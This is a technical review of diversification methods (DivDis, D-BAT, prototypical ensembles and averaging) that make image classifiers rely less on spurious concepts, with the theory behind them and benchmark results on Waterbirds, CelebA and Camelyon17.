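Training with different random seeds usually produces only classifiers that use the easier concept, even when classifiers that use the other concept would fit the labelled photos equally well. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced D-BAT, gives an extreme example with handwritten digits. Each digit has its own colour in the training images, so colour and shape predict the label equally well. An ordinary network ignored shape almost completely, scoring 12.3% when the test digits had random colours, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

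*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a simple setting. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two values differ. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a small share λ of the examples, and the remaining values are noise. The shortcut is easier to learn because it predicts the label by itself, while the first two values are informative only when the network combines them.

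Early in training, the weights on the shortcut and on the true rule both grow at a rate proportional to their own size, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly a factor of √d. It soon determines the network's answers. From then on, its weight w changes at each step by approximately

$$w_{t+1} - w_t \approx \eta\, w_t\,\bigl(1 - \lambda - \sigma(\gamma_t)\bigr)$$

Here η is the step size and σ(γ) is the network's typical confidence in the answer that the shortcut suggests, which starts near ½ and rises towards 1. As confidence rises, the loss on the ordinary examples almost disappears, leaving little to drive further learning, and the growth of the true rule's weight shrinks exponentially in γ. After the number of steps a network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions as d grows. The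 theorem holds with probability close to 1 over the random starting weights, so changing the seed would almost never help.

The proof requires exceptions to be very rare (λ much smaller than 1/log d). When they are more common, the formula suggests that the shortcut's weight starts to shrink once confidence exceeds 1 − λ, because the bracket becomes negative. In simulations with larger values of λ, some neurons then learned the true rule while others kept the shortcut. Large networks also don't always suppress the harder concept completely. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on fully correlated Waterbirds photos had learned to recognise birds, although it mostly classified photos by their background.

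### An early form: penalising inputs that earlier models used

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) had already tried to make later models rely on other concepts. Its method trains a network and computes, for each training example, how strongly a small change in each input would alter the output. It marks the inputs with the strongest effects, typically those at least 67% as strong as the largest. It then trains a new network that is penalised for sensitivity to the marked inputs, marks that network's strongest inputs as well, and repeats.

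Ross and colleagues tested this on tiny images in which either of two rules identified the class: whether the four corner pixels had the same colour, or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. With ordinary training, networks learned the corner rule from every random start. With the penalty, the second network learned the top-row rule, and the third, penalised for using either rule, had low accuracy. Ross and colleagues also added a grey square to each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test, and one round of the penalty raised accuracy to the level the same network reaches on digits without squares. In later rounds, some networks began to use the squares again.

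Penalising inputs works less well when a concept doesn't correspond to particular inputs. A pond covers thousands of pixels, so a new network could avoid the ones its predecessor used and still detect water from the rest. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with an older method that also diversifies models by their sensitivity to inputs. Each training image combined four small pictures, any of which predicted the label, while in each test only one of the four did. On 32 × 32-pixel images, 16 models from the older method learned to use only the easiest picture. Four DivDis heads scored 96.5%, 73.0%, 69.2% and 52.7% on the four pictures, where guessing would score 50%, so they learned to use three of the four to some degree. On smaller images, the older method did better than DivDis if it could train up to 96 models.

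### DivDis and the exact-opposite problem

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or heads, on top of shared layers, and most of the experiments use two heads. Each head learns to classify the labelled photos correctly. A further loss makes the heads' predictions statistically independent on the unlabelled photos, which come from the conditions in which people will use the model.

Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't be enough. Take a head that uses the ground and reverse all its answers on the unlabelled photos. The two heads now disagree on every one of these photos, yet both rely on the ground. Lee and colleagues therefore minimise the mutual information between the heads' answers:

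$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\big\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\bigr)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

In this formula, p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled photos on which head i answers a and head j answers b, while p_i(a) and p_j(b) are the shares for each head separately. If the heads are independent, every fraction equals 1 and the loss is zero. Suppose the unlabelled set has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand:

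| Pair of heads | Photos on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ground and an identical copy | 0% | 0.69 |
| Ground and its exact opposite | 100% | 0.69 |
| Ground and animal | 50% | 0 |

The loss penalises an exact opposite as heavily as a copy, and it is lowest for the pair that uses different concepts.

A head could also reach zero by answering "cow" to every unlabelled photo. To discourage this, Lee and colleagues add a loss that keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix, such as the one in the labelled data. Independence still doesn't guarantee a useful second concept. A head might classify labelled photos by the ground but unlabelled ones by something irrelevant, such as brightness.

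### D-BAT

D-BAT trains complete networks one after another. It trains h₁ in the ordinary way and then trains h₂ to fit the labelled data while disagreeing with h₁ on the unlabelled data. For each unlabelled photo, the loss measures agreement:

$$\mathcal{A}(h_1,h_2) = -\log\bigl(p_1(\text{cow})\,p_2(\text{camel}) + p_1(\text{camel})\,p_2(\text{cow})\bigr)$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models assign. If h₁ is 90% sure that the animal is a cow and h₂ agrees with the same confidence, the loss is −log 0.18 ≈ 1.7. If h₂ is 90% sure that it's a camel, the loss falls to −log 0.82 ≈ 0.2. Training h₂ minimises its ordinary loss on the labelled photos plus a weight α times this loss on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both models at once was unstable and tended to miss the simplest solution, which may be the right one.

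D-BAT tries to find the model that disagrees most with h₁ on the unlabelled photos while still fitting the labelled data. Nobody knows the correct answers on the unlabelled photos, but if some model is right on both sets, h₁'s error on the unlabelled photos is at worst equal to its disagreement with this most different model. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the method works in a simple case with two features that predict the label equally well. If h₁ uses only one feature and the features conflict in every unlabelled example, the best h₂ uses only the other.

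Training on the labelled photos stops h₂ from simply reversing all of h₁'s answers, since it would then get every labelled photo wrong. But h₂ could learn to tell the labelled photos from the unlabelled ones, classify both by the ground, and reverse its answers on just the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning another concept.

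Pagliardini and colleagues also object to DivDis's use of mutual information. If all the unlabelled photos showed cows on sand or camels on grass, a ground model and an animal model would always give opposite answers. Their mutual information would be as high as possible, so DivDis would wrongly avoid this pair. Pagliardini and colleagues confirmed this on a toy problem adapted from *Diversify and Disambiguate*, with unlabelled points only where the two concepts conflict. But in the problem as Lee and colleagues describe it, the unlabelled points cover all four combinations of the two concepts, so the correct pair has zero mutual information.

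D-BAT has the opposite problem on such a mixed set. Both models should classify a cow on grass as "cow", but the agreement loss still pushes h₂ towards "camel". Pagliardini and colleagues recommend a smaller α when the unlabelled data resemble the training data. DivDis is therefore better suited to a balanced mixture of photos, and D-BAT to one made up mostly of conflicting cases.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

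After DivDis has trained an animal head and a ground head, someone still has to find out which is which. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled photos by how much the heads' predictions differ, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets most of them right. One labelled photo of a cow in the desert can be enough to choose between the heads, but a cow on grass wouldn't help because both heads would predict "cow".

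Labelling random photos also works but wastes labels on cases where the heads agree. A worst-case bound in the paper implies that about 100 random labels are enough to pick the better of two heads with 95% confidence if their accuracies differ by 30 points. In practice, far fewer were enough. One test used images that joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or truck, with the photo determining the correct label. Finding the better head took 32 random labels, but only one when the image was chosen because the heads disagreed on it. Lee and colleagues also produced heat maps of the image regions that affected each head. One map covered the digit and the other covered the vehicle, so a person who knew the task could choose the better head without any new labels.

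D-BAT's experiments select between models by their accuracy on a labelled validation set. Its users can also average the models.

### The results in 2022

On Waterbirds, DivDis's advantage depended on whether background labels were available for tuning. Researchers usually tune methods against spurious concepts by worst-group accuracy, which requires such labels. When Lee and colleagues tuned by average accuracy instead, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.0%. The best competitor, Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a network and then retrains with extra weight on its mistakes, reached 62.5%. With background labels for tuning, JTT was slightly ahead, at 86.7% to 85.6%. On the CelebA face photos, DivDis scored 55.0% under either kind of tuning, while JTT scored 40.6% without group labels and 81.1% with them.

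Lee and colleagues then made the task harder by removing every exception from the training data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which also trains on this reduced version, reports 240 exceptions in the original training set. Without them, the background predicts the label perfectly. Lee and colleagues changed CelebA and MultiNLI in the same way. In their version of CelebA, lipstick predicts whether the mouth is slightly open. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the spurious concept. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO is a training method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss on the worst group.

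| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

JTT and Group DRO give more weight to training examples that break the correlation, and here there were none. DivDis had unlabelled photos in which the correlation was broken. For Waterbirds, these came from the validation set, whose even mix of backgrounds is close to ideal for the mutual-information loss. DivDis didn't always perform best. On a version of CelebA that paired wavy hair with high cheekbones, its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for Group DRO.

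Lee and colleagues tested whether selection alone explained DivDis's gains by using labels to choose the better of two independently trained networks on the fully correlated Waterbirds dataset. The chosen network had a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%, against 34.8% for the ordinary two-network ensemble. Selection helped little because neither network did well on the worst group.

They also compared how many target labels each method needed. One alternative added labelled exceptions to the training data and trained normally. Another used Kirichenko and colleagues' method of refitting the last layer, here on a small set with all groups equally represented. DivDis with 4 labels beat both methods with 128. The comparison isn't quite even, since DivDis also learned from the unlabelled photos, but it shows the benefit of already having a good head. DivDis needs the labels only to choose that head,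 whereas the other methods have to learn the concept from them.

Camelyon17 is a more realistic test, in which the task is to detect tumours in small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that an ordinary network trained on three of the hospitals scored 96.6% on new images from them, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. DivDis reached 90.4% at the test hospital, compared with 86.7% for Noisy Student, the best of the five other methods in its comparison that used unlabelled images. D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% when its unlabelled images came from the test hospital, and to 88.8% when they came from a different one. The DivDis experiment also took its unlabelled images from the validation set, so 88.8% is the fairer figure to compare with 90.4%.

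These gains are large, but the score for ordinary training varies between papers by as much as D-BAT's gain. It was 80.3% in Pagliardini and colleagues' experiments and 67.3% in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*. The networks differed, and Pagliardini and colleagues tuned theirs on labelled images from an unseen hospital. The best weight α for D-BAT was only one millionth, which makes it harder to tell how much the disagreement itself contributed. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that large networks need a small α because such networks can easily find shortcuts for disagreeing. Neither paper identifies the concepts that the models used on this task.

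Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on one medical example where the spurious concept is known. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain that doctors have already inserted to treat it. The useful measure is how often a model scores a patient with the condition higher than one without it. DivDis raised this from 71.7% to 73.7% for patients without a drain, and lowered it from 90.4% to 90.2% for patients with one. Both changes are in the direction expected if the chosen head relied less on drains, but the effect is much smaller than on Waterbirds.

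D-BAT's largest gains were on artificial data, such as the coloured digits, where accuracy rose from 12.3% to 90.2%. On Waterbirds it rose from 86.0% to 88.7%, but this is accuracy over the whole test set, so it isn't comparable with DivDis's worst-group figures. On Office-Home, which has photos and drawings of household and office objects, the better of D-BAT's two models scored 51.1% and the ordinary model scored 50.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

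In the same experiments, selecting the better D-BAT model beat averaging the two on Camelyon17 (93.1% to 91.9%) and Waterbirds (88.7% to 87.5%), but averaging was better on Office-Home (52.7% to 51.1%). We would expect this if averaging helps when both models are similarly good and hurts when one relies on a concept that no longer predicts the label.

Pagliardini and colleagues also used disagreement as a sign that an image was unfamiliar. They trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of small photos, gave D-BAT images from five other classes as unlabelled data, and tested the ensembles on unfamiliar images for which no answer could be right. Ordinary ensembles often assigned more than 90% probability to an answer, while most of D-BAT's probabilities were below 70%. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on the familiar classes, at 91.2% compared with 92% for the ordinary ensembles.

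### The leading methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have outperformed both on Waterbirds. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 93.8% for the best competing method in its tables. (The 95.1% mentioned earlier was on a version with corrected labels.) The method, inspired by D-BAT, also builds a diverse ensemble. It freezes a trained network and replaces the last layer with 15 classifiers, each labelling a photo by its distance to one learned point per class. A penalty keeps different classifiers' points for the same class dissimilar, and the method averages the classifiers' predictions.

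Much of the improvement probably comes from the training data rather than from diversity. To and colleagues train the new classifiers on labelled validation photos, in which birds and backgrounds are no longer correlated. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.9% with their ordinary network to 94.1%. Across four datasets, going from one classifier to 15 increased worst-group accuracy by a relative average of only 3.7%, too little to account for that rise.

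The leading method on the fully correlated version uses a single network rather than an ensemble. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) start with a network pretrained on images and captions. They paste cut-out birds onto many random backgrounds and train the network to represent each bird the same way on every background. Worst-group accuracy reached 91.8% with one pretrained network and 92.7% with another, which they believe are the first results above 90% on this task. Without the extra training, the same two networks scored 24.5% and 21.9%, so better pretraining alone doesn't explain the result.

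Zaazou and Thomas's method needs no photos from the target conditions, labelled or unlabelled, but someone must know beforehand that the background is the spurious concept and be able to cut it away. They say it wouldn't work on CelebA, where the spurious concept is part of the face. The cut-out birds and the backgrounds also come from the same two collections that Waterbirds uses, although the method improved worst-group accuracy by more than ten points on real animal photos too. DivDis and D-BAT still have the advantage of not requiring anyone to name the spurious concept.

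Recent work on Camelyon17 often starts from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many unlabelled tissue images. *PRISM* (2026) compares how well eight of them transfer between the hospitals. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) build on a foundation model pretrained on about 40 million images and focus on whether the classifier's confidence estimates are reliable. Because of the outside pretraining, they don't present their results as a standard leaderboard entry, and the results aren't directly comparable with the 2022 figures for DivDis and D-BAT.

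## A retest of DivDis and D-BAT with other data and other pretrained models

The best results for DivDis and D-BAT came from particular sets of unlabelled photos and particular pretrained networks. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied both the photos and the networks in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, where OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data. They ran each method's published code and assumed an oracle that always picks the best of the trained models. Real users have no such oracle, so they can at best match these accuracies.

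### The spurious ratio

Benoit and colleagues describe an unlabelled dataset D by its spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the spurious rule h_sp gives the same answer as the true rule h*:

$$r_D = P_{x \sim D}\bigl(h_{\mathrm{sp}}(x) = h^*(x)\bigr)$$

For cows and camels, the ratio is the share of photos in which the ground alone would correctly identify the animal. At a ratio of 1, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. At 0.5, the ground carries no information about the animal, and at 0 it always indicates the wrong one. The Waterbirds training photos have a ratio of 0.95. The validation photos that Lee and colleagues used as unlabelled data for DivDis have a ratio of 0.5.

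Calculating the ratio requires labels, but a small number is enough to estimate it. If an ordinary network has learned the spurious rule, the ratio is that network's accuracy on the unlabelled photos, and labelling 100 randomly chosen photos would give it to within about ten percentage points.

### Two rules on a square

Benoit and colleagues work out the effect of the ratio for points on a square. The true rule puts a point in class 1 if it lies in the right half, and the spurious rule does so if it lies in the bottom half. Labelled points come only from the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the rules agree. A model is any straight line through the centre, with class 1 on one side. They assume that ordinary training has produced the spurious rule, then find which line each method adds. Because DivDis normally trains its heads together, Benoit and colleagues use a sequential version,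 DivDis-Seq, which differs from D-BAT only in its loss.

At a ratio of 0, all the unlabelled points lie in the top-right and bottom-left quarters, where the rules conflict. D-BAT's loss is lowest for a line that contradicts the spurious rule on every one of these points. The true rule does this, and so does the spurious rule with its answers reversed, but the reversed rule gets every labelled point wrong, so D-BAT recovers the true rule. DivDis-Seq doesn't, because it favours answers that are independent of the spurious rule's. Here that means disagreeing with the spurious rule on half of the unlabelled points, and the true rule disagrees with it on all of them. The diagonal from bottom-left to top-right disagrees on half and fits every labelled point, so DivDis-Seq learns that line instead.

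At a ratio of 0.5, the unlabelled points cover the whole square. The true rule now disagrees with the spurious rule on exactly half of them, and DivDis-Seq finds the true rule. D-BAT's loss still favours disagreement everywhere, even in the quarters where the spurious rule is right. Only the reversed spurious rule disagrees everywhere, so D-BAT returns it even though it misclassifies every labelled point. This happens because the logarithm in the loss grows without limit as both models' probabilities for the same answer approach 1, and it eventually outweighs the labelled data. Real networks never assign a probability of exactly 1, so in practice D-BAT returns the reversed rule only if the weight α on the disagreement loss is also large.

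For ratios between 0 and 0.5, the DivDis-Seq line makes an angle of

$$\beta(r) = 90^\circ - \arctan\frac{1-2r}{1-r}$$

with the horizontal. The table adds each line's accuracy on points spread evenly over the square, which follows from the geometry.

| Spurious ratio | D-BAT finds | Accuracy | DivDis-Seq finds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True rule | 100% | Line at 45° | 75% |
| 0.25 | Reversed spurious rule | 50% | Line at 56° | 83% |
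| 0.5 | Reversed spurious rule | 50% | True rule | 100% |

In theory, D-BAT switches to the reversed rule as soon as the ratio rises above 0, but when Benoit and colleagues trained classifiers, the line turned gradually. On this problem, DivDis-Seq loses at most 25 points with the wrong ratio, while D-BAT loses up to 50.

### Composite images and faces

The same pattern appeared on the images that join a handwritten digit to a car or truck, where the digit always matched the vehicle in training. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other ratios. Choosing the best α separately for each ratio didn't remove the pattern. As the ratio approached 1, both methods did no better than guessing. This is unavoidable, since the two rules then agree on every unlabelled image.

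The effect was much smaller on CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour and the spurious concept was gender. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method again has its best result at the predicted ratio, but changing the ratio between 0 and 0.5 changes average accuracy by less than two points. At ratio 0, which should favour D-BAT, the two methods are equally accurate. Accuracy in the rarest group may change more than the average. Still, on real photos, unlabelled data that repeat the training correlation seem to be the bigger danger, as they lowered the methods' accuracy by 10 to 13 points. Such data are common because unlabelled data often come from the same source as the training data.

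Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of the ratio, or collecting unlabelled data with a ratio that suits the method.

### The choice of network

Benoit and colleagues then kept the data fixed and tried ten starting networks. Two had no pretraining, and eight were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos, with or without its labels. The table shows six of the ten. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracy on the fully correlated version. The Office-Home figures are average accuracy on photos of everyday objects, after training on product photos and clip art.

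| Network | Waterbirds: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, images alone (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Transformer, with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
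| Transformer, images alone (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| Transformer, images alone (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

The best network beat the second-best by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and dataset. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which network would do best, since the MAE transformer had the highest but never came first in these comparisons.

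Most of the variation on Office-Home has little to do with diversification. With ordinary training, too, the best network beats the second-best by almost 15 points, and DivDis did worse than ordinary training with seven of the ten networks. The effect of DivDis is clearer on Waterbirds, where it raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 pretrained with labels from 30.1% to 70.5%. But with the transformer pretrained on the same labels, it scored 22.7%, below the 33.1% from ordinary training. The papers that introduced DivDis and D-BAT both used the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels, which is the best of the ten on this task.

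The exact figures also depend on the set-up. Lee and colleagues reported 82.4% for DivDis on fully correlated Waterbirds, 12 points more than Benoit and colleagues found. The retest used a different build of the dataset and, to match D-BAT's conditions, left out the random image alterations that DivDis applies by default.

### How the best network depends on the data

A network that works well with one unlabelled dataset can fail with another, even when the training data is the same. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT by dividing the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and training networks to tell the groups apart. They took two spurious rules from earlier work, one that a simple fully connected network learns easily and one that a small ResNet learns easily. They trained only on images that both rules classified correctly, so each network could use the rule it learned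 easily without making any training errors.

They then built two unlabelled sets. In one, the rule that the fully connected network tends to learn was always wrong, and the rule that the ResNet tends to learn was right half the time. D-BAT reached 89.2% with the fully connected network and 56.7% with the ResNet. In the other set, the two rules were swapped, and D-BAT reached 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with the ResNet. D-BAT works when the rule learned by the initial model is wrong on the unlabelled data, and different networks learn different rules. So the spurious ratio describes an unlabelled dataset only in relation to a particular network.

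Building these datasets required knowing the correct labels and both networks' preferences. The experiment therefore shows how strong the dependence can be, but gives little evidence of how often a user would encounter it.

### Training more than two models

When neither of two models is good, training more may not help. Benoit and colleagues went from two models to five, using the second-best network in each comparison. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's best model stayed at 57.1%, and each model added after the first two scored about 45%. DivDis varied between 48% and 52%. On Office-Home, D-BAT gained 0.7 points and DivDis lost about three. DivDis did even worse with 64 heads, possibly because its loss averages over all pairs of heads and becomes hard to minimise.

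Part of the explanation for Waterbirds may be that the task has only two classes. Where two models already give opposite answers, a third must agree with one of them, so training it to disagree can't produce a new answer. Office-Home has 65 classes, so this can't be the reason there. More heads can help on simple problems. In a two-dimensional task much like the square, Lee and colleagues used DivDis to train 20 linear heads, which together covered the whole range of lines consistent with the labelled points.

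Neural networks are far more flexible than straight lines, and Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity by itself then guarantees very little. For N unlabelled examples in two classes, there can be 2N − 1 models that fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half of the examples, and are all no better than guessing. Take N = 4, and write 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. These seven models meet the conditions:

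1010, 1100, 1001, 0101, 0011, 0110, 0000

Any two models agree on two examples or on none, and no model gets more than two right. The construction comes from coding theory, where the same patterns help correct transmission errors.

Real networks don't learn arbitrary patterns like these. To check this, Benoit and colleagues took the labels that a D-BAT or DivDis model assigned to images, trained two new networks on them from different random starts, and measured how often the new networks agreed on further images. Agreement is high if the labels follow a regularity that networks learn easily. On a version of CIFAR-10 with a spurious rule, agreement was 0.82 for D-BAT and 0.81 for DivDis, close to the 0.83 for the true labels and well above the 0.63 for random ones. The D-BAT and DivDis models had therefore learned something systematic, but it was mostly the wrong thing, since they were only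 60.1% and 57.3% accurate.

### Why the training data can't identify the right concept

If every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand, the labels "cow" and "camel" could refer to either the animal or the ground. The labelled and unlabelled photos would be the same in both cases, so a procedure that uses only these photos must produce the same result whichever meaning is correct. Its classification of a cow on sand is therefore wrong under one of the two meanings. Unlabelled data can reveal that animal and ground are separate concepts, but a bias towards classifying by animal must come from something else. In the retest it came from the network's design and pretraining, which is probably why changing the network made so much difference.

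Labelled data from several environments, such as different hospitals, can supply the missing information if the spurious correlation varies between them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out when this is possible in a linear model with Gaussian noise. The label y depends only on the true features. In environment e, the spurious features are

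$$x_{\mathrm{sp}} = \mu_e\, y + \text{noise}$$

where μ_e sets how strongly they follow the label. Methods of this kind look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. If μ_e never changes, the spurious features also pass this test, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the true ones then can't be identified however large the sample is.

If μ_e does vary, identification is generally possible once the differences between environments cover every direction in which the spurious features can vary. With p such directions, this requires at least p + 1 environments. Under further assumptions, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between environments, so halving the difference quadruples it. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

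Even identifiable features may be impractical to find. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which exhaustive search needs only a moderate amount of data but, if an unproved hardness assumption is true, no fast algorithm succeeds. On synthetic data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

The Waterbirds results are less informative about diversity. Weakening the link between bird and background raised worst-group accuracy from 74% to 86% for a method that looks for stable features, but also from 68% to 84% for ordinary training. Most of the improvement probably came from the weaker spurious correlation itself.

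### A few labels as the missing information

Defenders of DivDis can accept all of this. Lee and colleagues say that choosing a head takes information beyond the labelled and unlabelled training data. They argue that very little of it is enough, since DivDis needed only four labels to beat its competitors in their experiments.

Using extra labels to choose between the heads is a good answer to the identification problem if one of the heads is good. It doesn't help with the failures in the retest, where the oracle already chose the better head. When the better DivDis head on a transformer has a worst-group accuracy of 22.7%, extra labels can't raise it.

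The user could instead find from the labels that both heads are poor and switch to another network, but this requires more labels. Distinguishing a worst-group accuracy of 71% from one of 57% takes roughly a hundred labelled photos from the worst group, and someone has to identify that group first. The saving in labels is therefore largest for users who already have a suitable network.

### Tests since 2023

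*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) later applied both methods to a larger problem. It trained ensembles of five models on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of object. The unlabelled data also came from ImageNet-R, which should have helped. With an oracle choosing the best member of each ensemble, D-BAT reached 44.3% accuracy and DivDis 40.8%. A single ordinary model scored 44.7%, and the best of five ordinary models trained with varied settings scored 45.4%.

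The disagreement losses had hardly any effect at this scale. On slightly corrupted photos, five D-BAT models gave an average of 1.04 different answers per photo, fewer than the 1.09 from five models that differed only in their random seeds. The test of the original methods is imperfect because Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last two layers of each network and trained D-BAT's models simultaneously, which Pagliardini and colleagues had found unstable. Rubinstein and colleagues' own variant, which uses hard training photos in place of unlabelled ones, produced much more disagreement. It did better than the ordinary ensembles when they averaged the members, but its best single member was only about as good as the best one in the ordinary ensembles.

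The losses may be part of the problem. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proves that several common losses for maximising disagreement are not Bayes consistent, so minimising them doesn't necessarily maximise the actual disagreement, even with unlimited data. It lists D-BAT among the methods that use such a loss and proposes a consistent replacement. A better loss might produce more disagreement, but it still couldn't determine which concept is right.

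The most favourable recent evidence for larger ensembles comes from the diverse prototypical ensembles of To and colleagues, in which each member has one learned point, or prototype, per class. The members train one after another, each on a different random subset of the validation photos. When member n trains, a penalty discourages overlap between its prototypes and the earlier ones for the same class:

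$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \sum_{k}\sum_{i \ne j} \frac{\bigl|\langle p_i^{(k)}, p_j^{(k)} \rangle\bigr|}{n\,d}$$

Here p_i^(k) is member i's prototype for class k, the sum runs over the n members so far, and d is the number of features. The penalty is zero when, for each class, the members' prototypes are at right angles to one another.

These ensembles did benefit from having more than two members. The average relative gain was 2.4% with five members, 3.3% with ten and 3.7% with 15, and it didn't grow beyond that. When every member trained on the same subset, the gain stopped growing at a much smaller number of members. Random subsets helped, and adding the penalty gave the best results.

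The size of the benefit varied between datasets. The table compares ordinary training, Kirichenko and colleagues' method of refitting a single last layer on validation data, and the full ensemble. All three use the same standard network and no group labels for training. ImageNetBG tests object recognition when backgrounds change.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Refitted last layer | Prototypical ensemble |
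|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 63.8% | 69.3% |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8% | 74.4% | 87.9% |

On Waterbirds, refitting one layer accounts for about 20 of the 22 points gained. On ImageNetBG, refitting slightly lowered the score, while the ensemble scored 11 points higher than ordinary training. Something about the ensemble clearly helped there, but it may not have been reliance on different concepts. To and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe the Waterbirds photos nearest to each prototype, and it found common themes such as habitat and pose. They call this evidence qualitative and have no theory of why diverse prototypes help.

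The results of To and colleagues qualify the finding that extra models add nothing, at least for ensembles that average their members and train on labelled data, but don't overturn the broader conclusion that information about which concept to trust has to come from outside the original training set. On Waterbirds, that information came from the balanced validation photos, which To and colleagues used both to train the prototypes and to choose the method's settings by worst-group accuracy.

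## Averaging image classifiers that rely on different spurious concepts

Users of DivDis need labels from the new conditions to choose a good model, and choosing can't help if no member of the ensemble is good. Averaging doesn't need these labels, because every member contributes to every prediction. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue that averaging can help even when every member relies partly on spurious concepts, as long as the members rely on different ones.

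### How two wrong answers can average to a right one

Suppose that in the training photos, dogs have black fur and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. Both get every training photo right. Then someone photographs a brown dog on grass:

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
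|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In a photo of a brown dog on grass, one model answers "cow" because of the grass and the other answers "camel" because of the brown fur. Their average is right because both models give "dog" some support for its shape, while their support for wrong answers is split between "cow" and "camel". Averaging would fail for a dog with dotted fur on grass, because both models would give "cow" the highest score.

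Lin and colleagues analyse a simple model with three classes to work out how much averaging should help. True features always indicate the correct class, while spurious features are certain to do so only in training. After the shift, each spurious feature has a probability p of switching to a class drawn at random, so it indicates each wrong class with probability q = p/3. A classifier counts the features that indicate each class and picks the class with the most.

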